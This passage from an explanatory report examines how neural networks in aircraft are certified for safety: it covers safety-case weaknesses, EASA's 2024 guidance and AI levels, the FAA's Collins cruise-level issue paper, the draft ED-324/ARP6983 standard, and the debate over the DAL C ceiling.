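AMLAS requires "sufficient" data and "sufficiently independent" verification, and developers propose what these words mean for their own product. They have an interest in deciding that what they already have is enough. Paul and colleagues likewise let engineers choose the processes and acceptance criteria for each premise.

Borg and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by deleting the word "sufficient" from the data requirements they had adopted. One requirement now calls for images at "all distances" from 10 to 100 metres. This wording is stricter, but no finite dataset can include all distances. The team's scenarios start pedestrians at intervals of 10 metres, so someone still had to judge that this spacing was close enough.

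The defence of the frameworks is that no general document could set one numerical risk limit for cancer screening, aircraft and cars. AMLAS takes acceptable levels of risk from domain experts or regulators and requires developers to justify their choices in writing. Paul and colleagues want a plan as detailed as the one aviation already requires for conventional software, with rigour that matches the design assurance level.

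This defence is convincing on the numbers, but a written justification doesn't remove the developers' interest in the outcome. Someone outside the team has to accept the numbers, preferably before the tests, when neither side knows which threshold the network will pass. A certification authority can do this for an aircraft, but a company that assesses its own product needs another arrangement, such as an outside assessor with the power to refuse.

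### Looking for reasons to believe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to safety cases in general because they encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

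The best-known failure of a safety case involved the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a recent safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded to such criticism with Assurance 2.0, a revised way of building safety cases. Authors have to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and record each one with its resolution. For SMIRK, a defeater might be "25 scenarios cannot cover 30 pairs". The team would then have to add scenarios or withdraw the claim. According to Paul and colleagues, Späth and others have used defeaters in arguments based on the Overarching Properties for three machine-learning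 systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want safety-case authors to consider how well the evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose developers claim that a network fails less than once in 1,000 landings, and it completes 300 test landings without a failure. A network that fails once in 1,000 landings on average would have a 74 per cent chance of doing the same, so the result only weakly supports the claim.

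Recording doubts about a network's safety helps only if the record includes the right ones. Developers who believe in their network may fill the record with doubts they can easily answer. It is therefore better to give the task to people who gain nothing from approval. The York method partly does this by having a separate team look for inputs on which the network fails.

### Confidence as a number

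Some researchers want to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument from scores for its parts. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these proposals and found that they can give implausible results. Supporters had usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of testing whether the method leads to better decisions.

Combining confidence scores for individual claims can give a misleading score for the whole argument. Suppose an argument needs 20 claims to be true, and an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, multiplying the scores gives 36 per cent. If the author merges the same claims into five broader ones and the assessor again gives each 95 per cent, the result is 77 per cent, although the evidence has not changed. Averaging is worse, because an argument with 19 claims that are certainly true and one that is certainly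 false would score 95 per cent even though it fails.

Supporters of scoring can answer that an assessor who only writes "acceptable" has also judged how confident to be, but has hidden that judgement. Scores can also show which claims most need further work, which is a reasonable use if nobody treats the total as a probability of safety. Unlike a score for "the data review was thorough", a confidence level calculated from failure-free tests follows from assumptions that a reviewer can examine, such as the independence of the tests.

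### Signs of a weak argument

A reviewer rarely has time to repeat the developers' work, but some weaknesses are visible from the documents:

- The criteria are newer than the test results. If the largest error in testing was 7.9 metres and the limit then rose from 7.2 to 8, the reviewer should ask what else changed. In the earlier error budget, that increase would be justified if the minimum runway width had also risen, from 45 to 46.6 metres. Dated versions of the requirements make this easy to check, and SMIRK's are public.
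- The operating envelope leaves out exactly those conditions in which the network failed. Excluding dusk is legitimate if the aircraft can recognise dusk and stop using the network. Otherwise the failures will still happen, and only the statistics improve.
- The proofs concern properties that were convenient to prove. AMLAS gives the example of a guarantee that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06, which is of little help to someone who needs to know how the network copes with rain. The reviewer should be able to trace each proof to a hazard, and each hazard to some evidence.
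- The argument relies on independence that nobody has measured. If the system compares several networks, the developers should report how often they fail together. For independent testers, the reviewer should ask who employs them and whether they ever exchanged data with the developers.
- The evidence covers less than the claim. In SMIRK's case, the claim concerns the whole recognition component and the model tests cover only one of its parts. The same thing happens when developers test a network before pruning it and present the results as evidence for the version on the aircraft.

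## What certification authorities accept

An authority has to accept the developers' safety case, and so far authorities accept very little. EASA will consider a frozen network, trained offline on labelled examples, if no part of it needs an assurance level above DAL C. The FAA has agreed with one manufacturer on how to show that one network complies at DAL D. Paul and colleagues assumed DAL A for their runway-alignment system, so its developers could not get it approved under EASA's 2024 guidance, however good their evidence.

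### EASA's conditions for a first application

EASA's guidance on neural networks is the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024. It is not law, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. The guidance becomes binding only when EASA applies it to an individual project. When an applicant proposes something that existing rules do not cover, EASA can write a Certification Review Item, which records the issue and how the applicant must deal with it. EASA can also impose a special condition, an extra requirement for that product, and already uses special conditions to apply its concept papers to certification projects.

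The limit on criticality applies to the "machine-learning constituent", which is the network and the data processing directly around it. EASA will initially reject any application in which this constituent contains an item at DAL A or B. Its reasons are that nobody has much operating experience with the guidance, and that some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels still lack an accepted means of compliance (an agreed way for applicants to show that they meet an objective). EASA intends to revisit the limit when it has more experience.

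EASA also sorts systems by how much they decide for themselves. These AI levels are separate from the design assurance levels.

| AI level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Organises or predicts information for a person | Pointing out another aircraft to the pilot |
| 1B | Suggests options, from which a person chooses | Proposing a radio frequency |
| 2A | Decides or acts automatically, while a person watches and can override it | Deciding whether to land or go around |
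| 2B | Shares tasks and authority with a person and can redistribute them during the flight | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Acts on its own, and a person intervenes only where safety requires it | One operator supervising a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Acts with no person in the loop | A drone that nobody supervises |

The 2024 guidance covers AI levels 1 and 2. A low AI level does not imply a low development assurance level (DAL), because a display that leaves every decision to the pilot can still cause a crash if it shows the wrong position while the aircraft is in cloud. An applicant therefore has to satisfy the limits on both AI level and DAL.

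### The W-shaped process and its evidence

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down the left side and tests up the right. The W-shaped process developed by EASA and Daedalean adds a second V for data and learning. The table lists an applicant's steps through this process, with the codes of some of the objectives in EASA's guidance.

| Step | What the applicant has to do | Objectives |
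|---|---|---|
| Describe the use | Define the operating envelopes of the system and the network | CO-04, DA-03 |
| Assess safety | Find out how the network can fail and what follows | SA-01 |
| Manage the data | Set requirements for completeness, accuracy and labels, and check the data against them | DM-07, DM-08 |
| Plan the learning | Choose performance measures, identify the training environment and propose a generalisation bound | LM-02, LM-03, LM-04 |
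| Verify the trained network | Show its performance, stability, robustness and generalisation | LM-09, LM-11 to LM-14 |
| Move it to the aircraft | Document every conversion and show that none degrades the network's behaviour | LM-06 |
| Verify the installed network | Check performance and robustness again | IMP-06, IMP-09, IMP-10 |

Applicants who want credit for their training software, for example by arguing that it reliably produces safe networks, must qualify that software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers that applicants rely on the software as little as possible and base their argument on the frozen network. If the aircraft's computer later changes, the old approval does not carry over automatically, and the applicant must analyze which objectives to meet again.

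EASA still requires a system with a neural network to be at least as safe as a conventional one. Safety assessments don't normally assign software a failure rate, but EASA wants the performance measures chosen for a network to yield an estimated probability for each failure mode that matters to safety. For a taxiway network, that would include the rate of errors beyond the permitted limit.

Applicants must also list the sources of uncertainty and classify each one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as too few photographs of wet paint at night, and developers can reduce it by collecting more data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or inconsistent labels, and some of it will always remain. EASA relies on the learning objectives to deal with missing knowledge. Applicants must assess and mitigate the effect of randomness on safety.

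In operation, the system must cope with inputs from outside the envelope. EASA expects some combination of monitoring, functions that keep the network's task going, and functions that keep the whole system safe. It acknowledges that detecting such inputs is much harder for images than for inputs made up of a few numbers. Image monitors have performed poorly on runway photographs, which suggests that this requirement will be one of the hardest for camera systems to meet.

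The guidance also requires explanations of the network's behaviour. Engineers need enough detail to trace an error, and pilots need to understand an output well enough to decide whether to follow it. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA expects additional safety measures if developers cannot fully explain the internal logic. This is a sensible concession, since a heat map of the pixels that influenced an estimate does not show that the estimate is right.

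### From guidance to rules

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. It published its first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The European Commission has to take the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account in aviation rules. In response, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2 and gives guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

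This proposal is generic. A second one is meant to fit it into the rules for individual areas of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic management, and EASA planned to publish it in 2026. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (10 September 2026) that the comment period on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. Until both proposals are in force, applicants have to negotiate project by project.

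EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and AI level 3. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. EASA also describes the draft as exploration, so the wider scope does not mean that the agency is ready to approve such systems.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool a company uses on the ground may not need qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output. Otherwise, a company that relies on the output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk. On this reasoning, a program that labels taxiway photographs would need little scrutiny if people checked every label, but a lot if they checked only a sample.

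### Waiting for the first approval

The leading candidate for a first approval has been Daedalean's traffic detector, which finds other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot. The company applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, the approval for a modification to an existing aircraft type. Daedalean states that in April 2022 the project received an issue paper from the FAA and a Certification Review Item from EASA. At the time, the company expected approval at DAL C in 2023 and planned a landing system for 2024 at DAL B, a level EASA has since excluded.

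The dates slipped repeatedly. The trade publication AIN (2025) reported in June that the two authorities had completed two of four audits and that the company expected approval by the end of the year. In October, the American pilots' association AOPA wrote that no authority had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* gives early 2026 as a possible date for a traffic detector. In January 2026, Aerospace Testing International reported that Destinus had completed its purchase of Daedalean for $225 million.

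EASA's September 2026 paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities lists the agency's guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved network. EASA would probably have mentioned a first approval to other regulators, so its absence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the detector had still not been approved almost five years after the application.

The first approval may also go to a different product. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected systems that warn of runway overruns to be approved before traffic detection. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reports that EASA has since approved such a system. However, AIN attributes the warnings to "predictive algorithms", which could be equations for braking distance. Without evidence that the product contains a trained network, this does not count as the first approval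 of one.

### The FAA and the Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA started with applications instead of general guidance. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap in 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the roadmap has seven principles. The FAA wants to use existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, and to adopt AI only where developers can assure its safety. It holds designers accountable instead of treating AI as a person, and it separates networks that no longer learn from those that do. It begins with less critical functions, gains early experience with lower-risk aircraft such as drones, and relies on standards agreed by industry.

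These principles don't specify what evidence an applicant must provide. The FAA settles that in an issue paper, which describes an unusual problem in one project and records the agreed method of compliance. The applicant proposes the evidence, and the FAA decides whether it satisfies the existing regulations.

Collins Aerospace used this process for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude for a flight. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. A conventional algorithm can calculate the altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. Collins and the FAA chose a function at DAL D, where an error has at most a minor effect, so they could work out the new kinds of evidence without much risk.

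Collins began with a white paper on three subjects:

- The design and intended use of the network, including its operating envelope.
- The training data and the training process, including how the company collected and prepared the data and which tools and settings it used.
- Test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the requirements for the function.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network because it was only one part of a larger software product. Collins had to provide the same assurance as for any other DAL D software, plus the new evidence.

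Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that developers can certify machine learning under existing processes if they supply enough data and analysis. The case supports this conclusion only for similar functions. An issue paper records how to show compliance and does not approve a finished product. The published account gives no error rates, network size or number of tests, so other applicants can follow its outline but would have to find thresholds elsewhere.

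The function also avoids two of the hardest problems with networks, because the conventional algorithm can calculate the right altitude for any input. This gives the developers a complete reference and as many labelled tests as their computing time allows. The low assurance level also helps, since DO-178C sets 26 objectives at DAL D but 62 at DAL C. The additional objectives include tracing the code to detailed requirements and measuring how much of the code the tests have run, which reveal little about a network. An applicant at DAL C would need an agreed substitute for these activities, but Collins did not have to provide one.

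A company that wants to sell in both the US and Europe has to satisfy both the FAA and EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process, the duplicated work could make networks uneconomic. They suggest that the two authorities accept each other's findings under their existing safety agreement, run joint pilot projects and publish their expectations for common uses. Daedalean's project already involves both authorities, so it could show whether they accept the same evidence.

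### The joint standard

The usual way to avoid duplication is a standard that both authorities recognise, such as DO-178C. For neural networks, that standard is supposed to be ED-324 / ARP6983, which is being written by a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International. They presented the seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, as well as air traffic management. The first issue is limited to networks that learn offline from labelled examples, at up to DAL C, and leaves out information security and human factors.

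The draft uses EASA's W-shaped process and the machine-learning constituent. For the taxiway network, the constituent would include the software that crops the photograph and adjusts its brightness, because a fault there can cause a wrong estimate even if the weights are correct. Developers then implement the constituent under existing software and hardware standards. Meeting those standards cannot show that the installed network still behaves like the trained one, so developers have to compare the two after integration. The number of objectives depends on how severe a failure's effects could be.

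The committee states that a deployed network is software, so it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A network that passes its tests will still make some errors, but the committee's position is compatible with EASA's request for failure probabilities if the requirement itself includes the tolerated error rate. A network that exceeds its limit on one photograph in 20,000 is then "correct" if the requirement permits one in 10,000. The committee seems to have this in mind when it equates safety with performance at set thresholds, in which case whoever sets the thresholds determines how safe a "correct" network is.

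The committee originally planned to publish the document in 2022. A first ballot at SAE International ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the target was June 2026, after a second ballot. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the document as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026. A companion document with worked examples, planned for the second quarter of 2026, has moved to June 2027. The first applicants may therefore have to work from the objectives without examples of how to meet them.

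Each authority will still have to recognise the standard after it is published. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries about the timing because it needs the standard for its new rules. EASA also insists that the text continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic management, include the whole path from requirements to installed network, and reflect practice across the industry. The FAA objects to the emphasis on process.

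The draft standard and EASA's guidance also set different limits for ground systems. Air traffic software has its own two scales, on which level 1 is the strictest. EASA excludes levels 1 and 2 on the first scale and levels 1 to 3 on the second, while the draft permits level 2 on the first and level 3 on the second. A supplier could therefore follow the draft standard and still fall outside what EASA said in 2024 it would accept.

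### Road vehicles and general industry

Other sectors ask for many of the same properties but seldom tie them to a fixed limit. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the existing safety standards. Developers derive requirements for the AI system from the vehicle's safety requirements, set requirements for the data, and argue that the system has the safety-related properties it needs, such as robustness and generalisation. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a numerical threshold for these properties. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before experts agree on a full international standard.

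UL 4600, which first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023, covers the whole autonomous product. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, including training data and the behaviour of machine learning in unusual conditions. It also calls for measurements in service to check whether the safety case's claims still hold. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it leaves developers to justify the failure rate they consider acceptable. This matters more for cars in the United States than it would for aircraft, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles before sale.

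For industrial machinery and other equipment, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how AI fits with functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. It covers properties such as transparency, robustness to changes in the environment and resistance to malicious inputs. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to contain them.

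TR 5469 also sorts AI technology by how well engineers can assure its safety. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify additional methods that compensate. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. Unlike the ceiling in aviation, this scheme can place a small network and a large one in different classes even if their functions are equally critical.

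### Whether the ceiling should stay at DAL C

The amount of flying required supports the ceiling for networks that developers can assess only by testing. Showing that a network meets the DAL C figure of one failure in 100,000 flight hours, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft could fly in a year at 3,000 hours each. The same fleet would need a century for the DAL B figure and 10,000 years for DAL A. Nobody has yet shown that a learning process deserves the trust that assessors place in conventional software development, and the joint committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B.

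This argument is much weaker for small networks that developers can verify by proof. Cofer argues for allowing some networks at DAL A, specifically those with a few numerical inputs whose limits are known. Under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, developers of conventional software can already replace some tests with mathematical proofs. A proof that covers every input in the operating envelope is stronger evidence than the tests that authorities accept for conventional software at DAL A. A ceiling on all networks restricts a function with five inputs as much as one that processes camera images.

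Supporters of the ceiling can argue that a small network may still be poorly specified. Researchers had proved many properties of the ACAS Xu prototype networks before Bak and Tran found encounters in which the networks steered an aircraft into a collision. Verification tools also make errors, so an authority would need separate evidence that their results are correct before relying on them at DAL A.

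These replies justify restricting an exception, but not refusing one. The best candidate is a network that replaces an existing algorithm or table whose behaviour the authorities already accept. The original is then a complete specification, and the remaining question is how far the network's output departs from it. If developers can prove a limit on that difference over the whole envelope and show that the system tolerates it, the usual objections to networks largely no longer apply. Collins has such a reference for its cruise-level adviser, but did not need a proof at DAL D.

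Service experience, the other condition EASA mentions, will not settle this question soon, because it can accumulate only after a first approval and the first products are likely to be advisory systems. Authorities would learn a lot about glare and false alarms from a million hours with a camera-based traffic detector, but very little about whether a proof is sufficient for a small flight controller. They could learn more by assessing a small network against the DAL A objectives while it flies in an advisory role.

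Designers may also be able to use a DAL C network in a more critical function. Where two independent parts must both fail to cause a catastrophe, ARP4754 allows one to have DAL C if the other has DAL A. A conventional monitor at DAL A could therefore guard against failures of a network at DAL C. EASA forbids lower levels for items inside a machine-learning constituent, but asks applicants to allocate the constituent's own level from an analysis of the whole system. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the rule more strictly, to mean that a network cannot have a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system. An applicant would need EASA's agreement on this point before designing the system around it, and would have to show that no shared cause can disable both parts.
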